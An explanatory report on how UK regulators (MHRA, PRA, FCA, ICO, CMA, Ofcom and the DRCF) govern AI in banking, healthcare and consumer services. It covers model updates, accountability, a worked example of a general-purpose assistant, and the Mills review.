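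The MHRA is also testing how these rules work for newer kinds of AI. In its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that opened in 2024, manufacturers, the MHRA and other health bodies examine a product together under controlled conditions. The first round included five technologies, among them one that used a language model to answer clinicians' questions from national medical guidelines and another that monitored hospital AI tools for changes in performance. A second round followed in 2025. The trials can show what evidence a manufacturer should collect, but they involve only a few products and don't change the law for the rest.

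### Banks: control over models in use

The PRA approves some of the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need, but not their chatbots or fraud detectors. Instead, its supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, sets out how it expects banks to manage the risk of losses from models that are wrong or that staff misuse. The statement is not a rule, but the PRA can use it to judge whether a bank has met the binding rules on risk management.

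SS1/23 has five principles. A bank should list its models and rank them by risk, govern them through its board and a named senior manager, and follow set standards for building and using them. People who didn't build a model should validate it, and the bank should have safeguards for models with known weaknesses. The PRA defines a model broadly enough to include software that summarises a customer's letter in writing.

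The PRA expects a bank to hold bought-in models to the same standards as its own. For a general-purpose model, the bank's validators have to rely on the supplier's documents and on tests with the bank's own cases. If the supplier updates the model, the bank must find out, decide how important the change is, and revalidate it if necessary. The bank doesn't need the PRA's permission to keep using the model.

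Formally, SS1/23 covers only banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. A small bank without that permission could buy the same chatbot and be subject only to more general risk rules. The PRA may ask for more from covered firms. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the PRA planned to refine the principles in 2026, and that firms wanted practical guidance and closer scrutiny of third-party models and data.

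The FCA is more concerned with the effect on customers. Its operational resilience rules require larger firms to identify their important services, such as payments, and to keep disruption within limits they set in advance. Under the Consumer Duty, firms must also notice if a service still works but has started to treat customers badly.

### Data and consumer law: assess, test and monitor

Under the UK GDPR, an organisation must protect personal data with security that suits the risk. AI adds some unusual risks, such as an attacker working out from a model's answers whether a particular patient's record was in its training data. The organisation must also complete a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The ICO expects most uses of AI with personal data to need one. If the organisation can't reduce a high risk, it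 has to consult the ICO before it starts.

Security in this sense has little to do with whether a model gives good medical advice. A diagnostic tool could keep every record confidential and still miss half the tumours. Data protection law has a separate accuracy principle, but the ICO doesn't require clinical trials.

The organisation has to review its assessment if an overnight update changes the risk to people. It would probably have to do so if the update lets the model search a customer's old messages, but probably not if it only improves the grammar of replies.

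The CMA asks businesses to test an AI agent before they use it, for example by comparing two versions, and then to check regularly that it gives the right results and complies with consumer law. In one of its examples, an agent that processes refunds sometimes ignores the shop's extended returns policy. The shop should quickly correct the agent's instructions or the steps it follows, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers.

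The CMA doesn't set a pass mark for AI agents or approve them in advance. The customer's rights are the same whether or not an overnight update caused the fault. The shop can rewrite its instructions to the agent but can't repair the underlying model, so if new instructions don't work, it may need to have its staff handle refunds again.

### The person or company that answers

All four regulators hold the company closest to the customer or patient responsible, but they identify it in different ways.

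In finance, both the firm and an individual within it are responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager who had insisted on tests before each update would have a good defence even if the tests missed something, and a much stronger one than a manager who didn't know that a supplier could change the model.

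No senior manager role is reserved for AI. The chief operations officer may answer for the technology, the chief risk officer for the controls and the head of lending for the loans. SS1/23 puts one senior manager in charge of the bank's overall system for managing model risk, but this doesn't make that person responsible for every bad model decision.

TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, told the FCA that its members were unsure how the rules for senior managers apply when the supply chain is complex and the technology provider unregulated. In TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, some members wanted the FCA to publish worked scenarios, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem. As with the Consumer Duty, A&O Shearman expected the FCA to clarify how the rules for senior managers apply to autonomous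 AI without changing them.

In medicine, the manufacturer is the company that sells the device under its own name, even if it didn't build every part. If a manufacturer puts another company's general-purpose model inside a diagnostic tool, the model counts as a component under the regulations, and the manufacturer answers for the whole device. The model's provider doesn't become a manufacturer just by supplying it.

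Under data protection law, a bank that sends customers' messages to a model provider for summarising is normally the controller, and the provider is a processor if it only follows the bank's instructions. The bank must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees and sign a contract setting out what the processor may do. If the provider uses the messages to train a model for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own lawful basis.

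Data protection law is the main way a British regulator can act directly against the provider of a model that a bank or hospital has bought. Even as a processor, the provider has its own legal duties to keep personal data secure and to tell the bank or hospital about a breach, and the ICO can fine it for failing to meet them. These duties don't require the provider to keep its model accurate at detecting tumours or fraud.

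The CMA has the simplest rule. Under its guidance of 9 March 2026, a business answers for an AI agent's conduct just as it would for an employee's, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A business that buys an agent should check that the supplier has prepared the agent to comply with consumer law, and the CMA suggests using the guidance when discussing this with the supplier.

Comparing the model to an employee helps customers, who don't have to work out which company caused a false statement about their rights. The comparison fits the business less well, because an employer can retrain staff, and staff don't usually change overnight because of another company's decision. A shop can ask its supplier for compensation if the contract allows it, though a small shop may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. In either case, the shop still has to answer to the CMA.

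### One update at a bank and a device maker

Suppose a provider replaces a general-purpose model with a new version that is better at most tasks but worse at detecting details mentioned only in passing. A bank uses the model to find messages from customers in financial difficulty, so that trained staff can help them. A device maker uses it in software that scans referral letters from family doctors to identify patients who may have cancer.

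The old version missed 2% of messages from customers in difficulty, and the new one misses 6%. If the bank receives 5,000 such messages a month, the number missed rises from 100 to 300.

| Stage | Bank | Device maker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before first use | Independent validators test the model on past messages. The bank completes a data protection impact assessment. | The maker gathers clinical evidence for one version and, above class I, obtains a certificate from an approved body. |
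| The provider announces a new version | The staff responsible for the model compare it with the old one. Validators review any important change. | The maker tests the new version and tells its approved body first if the change is substantial. |
| The version changes without notice | Staff who monitor the model look for a rise in missed messages and have people read the messages if they find one. | The maker restores the old version or switches the function off, because its evidence doesn't cover the new one. |
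| The change has caused serious harm | The bank contacts the customers, puts things right and tells the FCA. | The maker reports the incident to the MHRA within the legal deadline and warns hospitals. |
| Who answers | The bank, and possibly the senior manager responsible | The manufacturer |

The third stage is the hardest. If the bank checks only 50 messages from customers in difficulty after the update, it has about a one in five chance of finding no more than one miss, which is what it would have expected from the old version. With 500 messages, it should expect about 30 misses instead of 10 and would almost certainly notice the difference. The bank therefore needs a large set of test messages with known correct answers. The device maker also needs a large test set, but missed cancers are rarer and take longer to confirm.

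Either company can use its contract to plan for model changes that might otherwise happen overnight, because providers often let business customers stay on a fixed version of a model for some time. When the provider withdraws that version, though, the customer has to validate the new one or stop using the model. The British regulators don't generally require a provider to give notice that an update will make a model worse at a customer's task, so the customer has to negotiate for that notice.

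The duties come closest to conflicting when an update fixes a security flaw. If the old version can leak patients' letters, data protection law requires the device maker to act quickly, while device law requires it to be sure the new version is safe for patients. The maker can usually comply with both by switching the function off and having staff read the letters while it tests the update. If a hospital no longer had enough staff to read them, switching off the function would put patients at risk, and the MHRA and the ICO would need to agree on what the maker should do first.

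The more common problem for the bank is duplicated work. One update can lead to a validation report under SS1/23, a revised impact assessment for the ICO and new evidence of customer outcomes for the FCA. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counted five bodies that had published material relevant to AI in financial services within 18 months, each with a different mandate, audience and set of legal tools. The same 500 test messages could support all of the bank's records, but no regulator has published a common format for them.

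### How well financial firms know the models they buy

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed financial firms about AI every two years. The latest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), received responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the firms were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned against comparing the years directly because the respondents and the survey's scope had changed.

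Firms are relying more on outside suppliers, particularly for the systems they consider most important:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all AI systems that third parties supply | 33% | 39% |
| Share of AI systems that firms rate as highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Share of highly material systems that third parties supply | 35% | 53% |

The last two rows combined imply that only about 4% of all systems in 2026 were both highly material and from a third party. That is a smaller proportion than in 2024, but firms reported many more systems in total, and the number of highly material ones rose. The results also depend heavily on a few companies, since ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems reported (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

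Wraight reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI they had built, but only 24% had deep knowledge of the AI they had bought. For bought-in systems, 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the vendor. The most common governance difficulty, named by just over half, was applying model risk principles to vendors' models. SS1/23 sets covered firms the same standard for built and bought models, so many of them may be struggling to meet it.

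Good policies don't necessarily solve the problem. DIGIT notes that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. A bank without monitoring probably wouldn't notice the Tuesday update until customers complained.

Firms have so far given their AI agents limited freedom. Although 80% of those that completed the full survey had deployed agents, only 2% had any that could start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for trades, payments or approving outcomes for customers. For now, this limits the harm a bad update could do. The survey may not represent all firms, though, because those that manage AI badly may have been less willing to answer.

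The FCA had found similar problems before the survey. In April it published the results of its work with about 140 firms during 2025. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that firms found it hard to judge whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own limits on risk. The FCA added no requirements in response.

The FCA became more specific on 19 October, when it published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from its supervision, its discussions with industry and its testing programmes for firms. They cover governance and accountability, operational resilience and the Consumer Duty. The FCA warned of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*.

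The examples interpret existing rules, but they may affect enforcement. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in the analysis that LawFuel published, advised firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to prove that they meet the FCA's expectations. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expected action over failings the FCA had detected at more than 200 companies. Lawyers who advise on compliance have an interest in predicting a crackdown, and Bird & Bird had found no FCA enforcement action over AI when it surveyed the regulators. A firm that ignores a published example of poor practice will still find it harder to argue that its senior manager took reasonable steps.

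Asking each bank to examine its supplier more carefully has limits when many banks use the same one. In the 2026 survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. The Treasury has now designated companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups as critical third parties. The financial regulators were due to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026.

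Wraight notes that this oversight concerns resilience, and that banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers. It would clearly cover a cloud failure that stopped payments at several banks, but it might not cover a model that stayed online but missed more customers in difficulty. The four designations don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, although banks can get some of their models through the designated cloud companies. The Bank of England has asked for help with this wider problem from the AI Consortium, a group of public and private organisations that it set up with the FCA in 2025. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* lists dependence on a small number of model providers among the risks that the consortium's members are studying.

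The FCA has also begun to address technology companies directly. It says its November page on AI agents is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. But the FCA can't enforce the page's expectations against a technology provider as it could against a bank, unless the provider carries on a regulated activity or falls under another of the FCA's powers.

### The National Commission's proposals for healthcare

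The MHRA has been more willing than the FCA to consider changing its rules. In September 2025 it set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an expert advisory body with no statutory powers, to recommend a new framework. The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

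In finance, by contrast, respondents to the Mills review were broadly content with the framework, but the two exercises had different respondents and asked different questions. Mills heard largely from companies about whether they could use AI under the existing rules, while the commission asked whether the rules kept AI safe. People who answer a call for evidence are more likely than others to want change, so the 73% figure doesn't measure opinion across the health service.

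The commission reported on 10 September 2026. Its recommendations include staged authorisation for new AI, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. For example, a manufacturer might first supply its referral software to a few hospitals under close supervision, then sell it more widely once the results were good enough.

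The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* sets out the commission's other recommendations, which include continuous monitoring of devices in real use, public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair and England's Patient Safety Commissioner, said patients wanted clear accountability and to know when AI is used.

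These measures would bring medical regulation a little closer to the PRA's approach by paying more attention to how a system performs after release. Continuous monitoring could catch the Tuesday update before a hospital reports a missed cancer. It would work best if manufacturers also had a right to advance notice of changes from the companies whose models they build on. When the commission reported, the government and the MHRA had not yet decided which of its recommendations to accept.

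## One general-purpose assistant under four regulators

A general-purpose assistant can do some of the work of a doctor or a financial adviser without legally being either. Each of the four regulators has its own test for whether it covers a product, and the tests depend on different facts. A company needs clinical evidence for the MHRA only if its product is a medical device, and it owes customers the Consumer Duty only if the FCA regulates what it does for them.

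Suppose a 57-year-old woman pays £20 a month for an assistant built on a general-purpose model. The provider advertises it as help with everyday life, and its terms say that it doesn't give financial or medical advice. In one day it does four things:

- It reads statements from her two pensions and suggests moving the smaller one into the larger one to save on charges.
- When she mentions that her chest feels tight on the stairs, it says she has probably strained a muscle.
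- It finds a cheaper broadband deal and signs her up for 24 months.
- It stores what it has learned about her so that it can tailor later answers.

### The pension suggestion

The FCA's test is whether a company carries on a regulated financial activity. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a company needs authorisation if it carries on a listed activity involving a listed product, such as advising on a personal pension, and does so "by way of business". Mills describes "by way of business" as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. Carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation is a criminal offence that can lead to two years in prison.

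Telling the woman that combining pensions can reduce charges would be general information, but the assistant recommended a particular move based on her own statements. Suppose the smaller pension holds £20,000 and charges 0.9% a year, while the larger one charges 0.4%. Moving the money would save her about £100 a year in charges. But suppose the smaller pension is also an old one that guarantees her a retirement income of 9% of the pot, or £1,800 a year. The same £20,000 would buy only about £1,300 a year elsewhere, so she would give up about £500 a year for life.

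Because her guaranteed pension is worth £20,000, the company holding it doesn't have to check that she has taken advice from an authorised adviser before transferring the money. That check is normally required only for guaranteed pensions worth more than £30,000. She could complain to the ombudsman if an authorised adviser overlooked the guarantee, but not if an unauthorised provider did.

The suggestion looks a lot like financial advice, but the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit. Tools built specifically to give financial advice are probably inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), which reports both positions. The lawyer Gareth Fatchett questioned the FCA's position and tested it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice (Fatchett, 2026, *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious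 breach of the regulatory perimeter?*).

The wording of the law partly supports Fatchett. An unauthorised company's comments on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment can count as advice even if they aren't tailored to the customer. The narrower definition, which requires a personal recommendation, mainly benefits FCA-authorised firms.

The provider could reply that it sells a general assistant, and that answering some questions about pensions doesn't put it in the business of giving pension advice. Mills considered this unsettled and wanted legal experts to examine how the "by way of business" condition applies to general-purpose tools. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he thought that a chatbot's personal recommendations could blur the boundary with regulated advice, and that continuous, adaptive ones might start to resemble it.

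### The comment on chest pain

The MHRA treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, that intention is judged by what the maker writes on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising, so a product doesn't become a medical device just because a customer uses it as one.

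The MHRA's 2023 position on language models follows from this test. A general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer doesn't claim it has a medical use, but a model developed, adapted or promoted for a medical purpose is likely to be one. The assistant therefore falls outside the regulations, even if the woman has heart disease and the comment about a strained muscle persuades her not to see a doctor.

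Under the MHRA's guidance on software, a company can't avoid medical device regulations by writing "this is not a medical device" in its terms if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, such as by advertising a symptom checker. An assistant would be harder to classify if it had a health section that connected to people's medical records, and its provider publicised that doctors had helped test it but said it was not for diagnosis. The MHRA would have to judge the provider's material as a whole.

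Relying on the maker's purpose makes sense because people also look up symptoms in encyclopaedias and search engines, and the law would be unworkable if each search made the publisher a device manufacturer. This reasoning is less convincing when a provider can see from its records that many customers ask about symptoms, and trains its model to answer them well.

### The broadband contract

The CMA's test is much easier to meet. Consumer law applies to a trader's commercial practices, which include almost anything a business does to promote or supply a product to consumers, even if the product is another company's. The provider is a trader because it sells the assistant, and it would still be one if it gave the assistant away and earned commission from broadband companies. If the assistant ranked deals by commission and told the woman it had found the cheapest, the CMA could act against the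 provider.

Ofcom's broadband rules require the company to supply a short summary of the contract before the customer agrees to it, but they don't require the assistant to show her the summary. She can normally cancel within 14 days, but only if she notices the contract in time.

FCA rules could apply again when the assistant pays for the contract. If it only enters her card number on the broadband company's payment page, it does little more than a browser's autofill. But if it instructs her bank to send the money, the assistant's provider may be offering a payment service that needs authorisation.

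It is also unclear who should bear the loss if the assistant buys the wrong thing. Banks and other payment companies are generally liable for unauthorised payments. But the law firm Pinsent Masons points out that a customer who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month hasn't specifically authorised any one transaction. A broadband contract at £32 a month fits that budget but commits the woman to paying £768 over two years.

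Consumer law also gives her some protection against the assistant's other mistakes. Because she pays for the service, it has to meet legal standards of quality or care, and the provider can't use its terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. However, she would have to prove her case in court. Mills cites a 2025 paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which found that consumer protection law applies whatever the technology, but that how well it works can depend on the context.

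### The stored information

Under the ICO's test, the heaviest duties fall on controllers. The provider is plainly a controller because it decides what the assistant stores, how long to keep it and whether to train future models on it. The woman has no duties under data protection law because her own use is a household matter, but that exemption doesn't extend to the provider.

The note about her chest is health data, so the provider will probably need her explicit consent to keep it. A warning not to share sensitive information wouldn't remove this duty if the assistant stored the information anyway.

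Data protection law mainly covers what the assistant records about a user, rather than the quality of its suggestions. If it stored "has heart disease" when she had only mentioned a tight chest, she could have the record corrected, but she couldn't use that right to get better advice about her pension.

### What a disclaimer changes

The provider's description of its product matters most to the MHRA, because the provider's stated purpose is central to the legal test. It matters less in finance, where the test formally depends on the activity, so an adviser can't make advice unregulated by labelling it "this is not advice". But the FCA currently distinguishes between general-purpose tools and tools built for advice, so a broad purpose helps keep the assistant outside the FCA's perimeter. A disclaimer also supports the provider's claim that it isn't offering a financial service.

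Neither the disclaimer nor the broad purpose has this effect under consumer or data protection law. The provider is still a trader when it sells the assistant and a controller when it decides what to store. A disclaimer may even help the CMA show that an advert was misleading, if the advert promised expert help and the small print told customers not to rely on it.

So the CMA can act against the provider over a misleading claim about the assistant's abilities, and the ICO can act over misuse of the woman's health data. Neither is equipped to decide whether she should have kept her guaranteed pension or gone to hospital. The other two regulators specialise in these matters, which were the riskiest the assistant dealt with that day.

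### The same model in a bank's app and a hospital

Suppose the woman's bank puts the same model in its app, and the app makes the same pension suggestion. The bank needs FCA permission to give this advice and must make sure the advice suits her. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA has reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents.

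The bank could also use "targeted support", a newer regime under which authorised firms can make recommendations to groups of customers with common characteristics but can't fully tailor them to one person. Regulated firms told Mills that they were restricted from giving the personalised support that unregulated AI platforms can offer. A cautious bank might set its app to refuse the pension question. The customer could still get an answer from the general assistant, but the company behind it owes her less protection than the bank does.

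A hospital might use the model to listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In 2025 guidance, NHS England treated a tool that only transcribes speech as probably not a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation as probably one. A summary could leave out a symptom or add a conclusion the doctor never reached.

The medical rules therefore apply more readily when a doctor can catch a mistake. If the hospital's tool writes "probably muscular" in the woman's notes, a doctor should read it, and the MHRA can act against the manufacturer if the tool is unsafe. No doctor reads it when her own assistant tells her the same thing at home, and the MHRA has no power over the assistant's provider.

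| | Consumer assistant | Bank's app | Hospital note-taking tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulated financial activity (FCA) | Outside, in the FCA's view, when it only answers questions; possibly inside if it makes payments | Inside; the bank answers | Outside |
| Intended medical purpose (MHRA) | Outside, unless the provider promotes it for medical use | Outside | Probably inside if it summarises, and outside if it only transcribes |
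| Trader's commercial practice (CMA) | Inside; the provider answers | Inside; the bank answers | Usually outside for NHS patients, inside for a private clinic's customers |
| Controller of personal data (ICO) | The provider | The bank, usually with the provider as processor | The hospital, usually with its suppliers as processors |
| Specialist regulator for a bad pension suggestion | None | FCA | Not relevant |
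| Specialist regulator for a bad comment on chest pain | None | None | MHRA for the tool, Care Quality Commission for the hospital's care |

None of the three products clearly faces conflicting duties, and for general-purpose assistants, gaps in regulation are a larger problem than conflicts. The consumer assistant comes closest to a conflict. Its provider may need records of what the assistant bought and on whose instructions, but data protection law limits how long the provider can keep personal data. The provider can usually satisfy both requirements by keeping a record of the purchase and deleting the rest of the conversation.

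### Ofcom's reach over chatbots

The assistant probably counts as a search service under the Online Safety Act because it searches many sites to compare broadband deals. Ofcom told AI companies in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service, if it searches more than one website or database, or if it can generate pornography. If the provider removed the broadband search, the assistant could fall outside the Act, into the gap that Narayan described and the government plans to close. The Act would also normally exclude the bank's app, if it searched only the bank's own information, and a note-taking tool that only hospital staff could use.

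Applying the Act to the assistant wouldn't help the woman with her pension or her chest pain. Ofcom enforces duties about illegal content and content harmful to children, such as material that encourages suicide. It doesn't check whether ordinary financial or medical answers are correct.

### The critical third parties regime

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a technology supplier as a critical third party if a failure in its services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then set rules for those services, demand information, investigate and give directions. As a last resort, they can stop the supplier from serving financial firms.

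The Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies designated so far matter to banks mainly as cloud suppliers. According to Mills, the regime could also cover providers of newer technologies if they met the criteria. A designated company must identify what its services depend on, set a limit on the disruption it will tolerate, prepare for failures and test those preparations.

The regime covers only services to financial firms, so the designation of a Google company doesn't let the FCA supervise what the Gemini app tells people about their pensions. Mills suggested that the FCA consider asking the government for stronger powers under the regime, which is currently limited to systemic issues.

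### How many people rely on these tools

Mills's statement that more than a quarter of consumers trust these tools comes from an April 2026 online survey by Yonder Consulting of 5,026 people with a bank account. About 26% agreed that such tools provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed. The 26% figure measures trust rather than use; only 16% of those who managed their finances in some way, such as by budgeting or saving, said they used AI to help.

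Like the woman, one in five of those users had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements. That is roughly 3% of everyone surveyed, which would be a large number of people if the share holds across the country. Another concern for regulators is that 20% of respondents said they would use an AI tool that acted autonomously within goals they set.

In the same survey, only 40% of respondents knew that there was no formal route to redress if something went wrong after someone used a general-purpose tool for financial advice. The other 60% included people who said they didn't know. A second FCA survey, in July, covered 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. EconoTimes reports that 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*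 (Grice, 2026) puts the figure for young investors at 40%.

These surveys show that many people misunderstand their protection, but they can't measure how much money people have lost. Consumer groups told Mills of several cases of people making poor decisions after relying on inaccurate or incomplete AI answers. Ministers already knew of the concern. In a question recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services* (2025), a peer cited research by the consumer group Which? that found chatbots giving inaccurate financial advice. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, replied that many people lacked the support they needed and were turning to general-purpose models for help.

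That lack of support is also the best argument against banning such answers. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. Without a chatbot, many of the others would decide alone, and they might also be wrong. Greg Davies of the financial software company Oxford Risk doubted that general chatbots would fill the gap. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, he argued that AI improves outcomes only if it is built on a real understanding of the client.

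### The proposed perimeter review

The FCA's official summary, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), lists "Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter" as the first of seven recommendations. Mills recommended a review of general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months of his report, which was published on 6 July 2026, so the deadline falls between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027.

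The review would examine how people use these models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could result. It would also consider whether unregulated companies have an unfair advantage over regulated ones. The FCA could then change its guidance, recommend that the government change the regulatory perimeter, or leave things as they are. Mills thought guidance could provide early clarity without new legislation.

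PIMFA, a trade association for wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed the proposal and wanted fair competition for regulated firms, according to International Adviser. Its members would benefit from rules on chatbots because they compete with them. But the request is reasonable if a bank has to refuse a question that an unregulated assistant can answer.

If every general-purpose assistant needed full authorisation, providers might block all questions about money. Mills pointed to a narrower option, the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring full authorisation. For example, the Treasury could designate personalised pension recommendations, and the FCA could require assistants to check for guarantees before making them. Someone would still have to define a personalised recommendation precisely enough for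 a provider to know when its model had made one.

Mills wanted the FCA to seek direct powers under that regime in the longer term. He also recommended giving the FCA and other sector regulators direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which the CMA uses to enforce consumer law.

### What the FCA has done since July

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response on 19 October in a speech titled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice, but set no deadline.

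Better disclaimers could correct the misunderstanding the surveys found. But they wouldn't give anyone a right to compensation, and a provider could point to them as further evidence that it wasn't offering regulated advice. They would work best alongside product changes, such as having the assistant ask about guarantees before it suggests moving a pension.

Three days after the speech, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reported that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, had ruled out calling for new AI legislation. The FCA could still issue new guidance on the existing perimeter, but this position is hard to reconcile with Mills's longer-term recommendation to seek new powers.

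In November, the FCA went further than an earlier joint statement on personal AI agents by the DRCF's members. Albu reports that the FCA's page about agents told firms that calling themselves technology providers wouldn't exempt them from authorisation. They may need authorisation for activities such as payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice. The FCA acknowledged that the boundary for authorisation can be hard to apply when a language model uses a customer's personal context, as the woman's assistant did with her pension statements.

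The FCA's main concern was agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) concluded that technology companies could come within financial regulation as their products gain these abilities. The woman's provider should therefore check whether it is now regulated each time it adds a function. If an update let the assistant carry out the pension transfer as well as suggest it, the provider would find it much harder to argue that it was only supplying information. The FCA said it would use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary, and would keep assessing products as they changed.

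Banks also have to prepare for customers who use AI agents to deal with them. The FCA expects banks to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept its payment instructions. On 30 November the FCA added that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). It also plans a "policy sprint" on agents with firms, policymakers and technology providers. EconoTimes reports that the FCA will work with other regulators and leading AI developers on a framework for identifying agents and deciding who is accountable for them.

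These steps give the provider a clearer warning about how its assistant handles money than about what it tells users. By early December the FCA had explained how the existing regulatory perimeter applies to agents but had not asked the government to change it. If the FCA continues to treat general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, the CMA will remain the main regulator able to act when one misleads people about their finances. Mills recommended that the FCA strengthen its cooperation agreements with the CMA and other authorities whose powers extend beyond the FCA's perimeter.

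## How well voluntary coordination has worked in the UK

Nobody can make the FCA, the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom interpret the five principles in the same way. They coordinate by choice, mainly through the DRCF. They have shared research and agreed on general positions, as they did on personal AI agents in autumn 2026, shortly before a major launch. They have found it much harder to give a company a joint answer about its own product. When the DRCF offered such answers for a year, the companies it accepted waited between three and almost six months for them.

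### How the DRCF works

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up the DRCF in 2020, and the FCA became a full member in April 2021. The four regulators share its costs equally. It has around 20 full-time staff, according to an Institute for Government estimate that Rijo cites, and some of them are on loan from the members. Experts from the regulators join this core team for particular projects, according to the DRCF's website.

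Each autumn the DRCF asks businesses, academics and campaign groups where the regulators' rules overlap or conflict. The four chief executives then agree a workplan, which they publish by the end of April. The 2025/26 plan included digital identity and research on economic growth, and the 2026/27 plan includes research on consumers' attitudes to the risks of AI.

Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the chief executives must agree unanimously on the workplan, the budget and any new member. Their decisions "cannot direct or compel" a regulator, and a member can leave with at least three months' notice. If staff on a project disagree, they go first to the project's senior sponsors and then to directors at each regulator. If the chief executives can't agree either, no higher body can settle the dispute, because the government refused in 2022 to create a board with power over the members.

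Suppose the ICO wanted banks to tell customers exactly why software had frozen their accounts, and the FCA thought this would help fraudsters. The DRCF could bring the two regulators together and help them draft a compromise. If neither gave way, each could publish its own guidance and leave the banks to reconcile the two versions.

Voluntary cooperation can still resolve a tension between regulators. Google once planned to stop other companies' tracking cookies from working in its Chrome browser. This appealed to the ICO because it promised less tracking, but the CMA feared that it would strengthen Google's own advertising business. In May 2021 the two regulators issued a joint statement arguing that privacy and competition were complementary, and updated their agreement on sharing information. The CMA then worked with the ICO on the case and in February 2022 accepted legally binding commitments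 from Google. Both regulators could get most of what they wanted by changing Google's behaviour, so the case is weaker evidence about what would happen if one had to give way to the other.

### The MHRA and the PRA

Neither the MHRA nor the PRA belongs to the DRCF. To join, a regulator needs statutory powers over digital services that overlap significantly with the members' powers, and all four members have to agree. The MHRA could make a reasonable case for joining, since it regulates medical software that handles patients' data. But it would have to help fund and staff a forum that spends much of its time on online platforms. If both regulators joined, unanimous agreement would also be harder to reach, because the number of pairs of members that might disagree would rise from six to fifteen.

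The PRA's absence matters less for its relationship with the FCA, because the Financial Services and Markets Act requires the two to coordinate. The Act also lets the PRA order the FCA not to take an action that could threaten financial stability. A bank facing conflicting demands from the PRA and the ICO has no similar procedure to rely on.

The DRCF holds quarterly roundtables with other regulators and involves them in some projects, such as the fairness workshops that the Bank of England joined. These meetings help regulators learn about each other's plans, but regulators outside the DRCF have no vote on what it does.

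### The AI and Digital Hub

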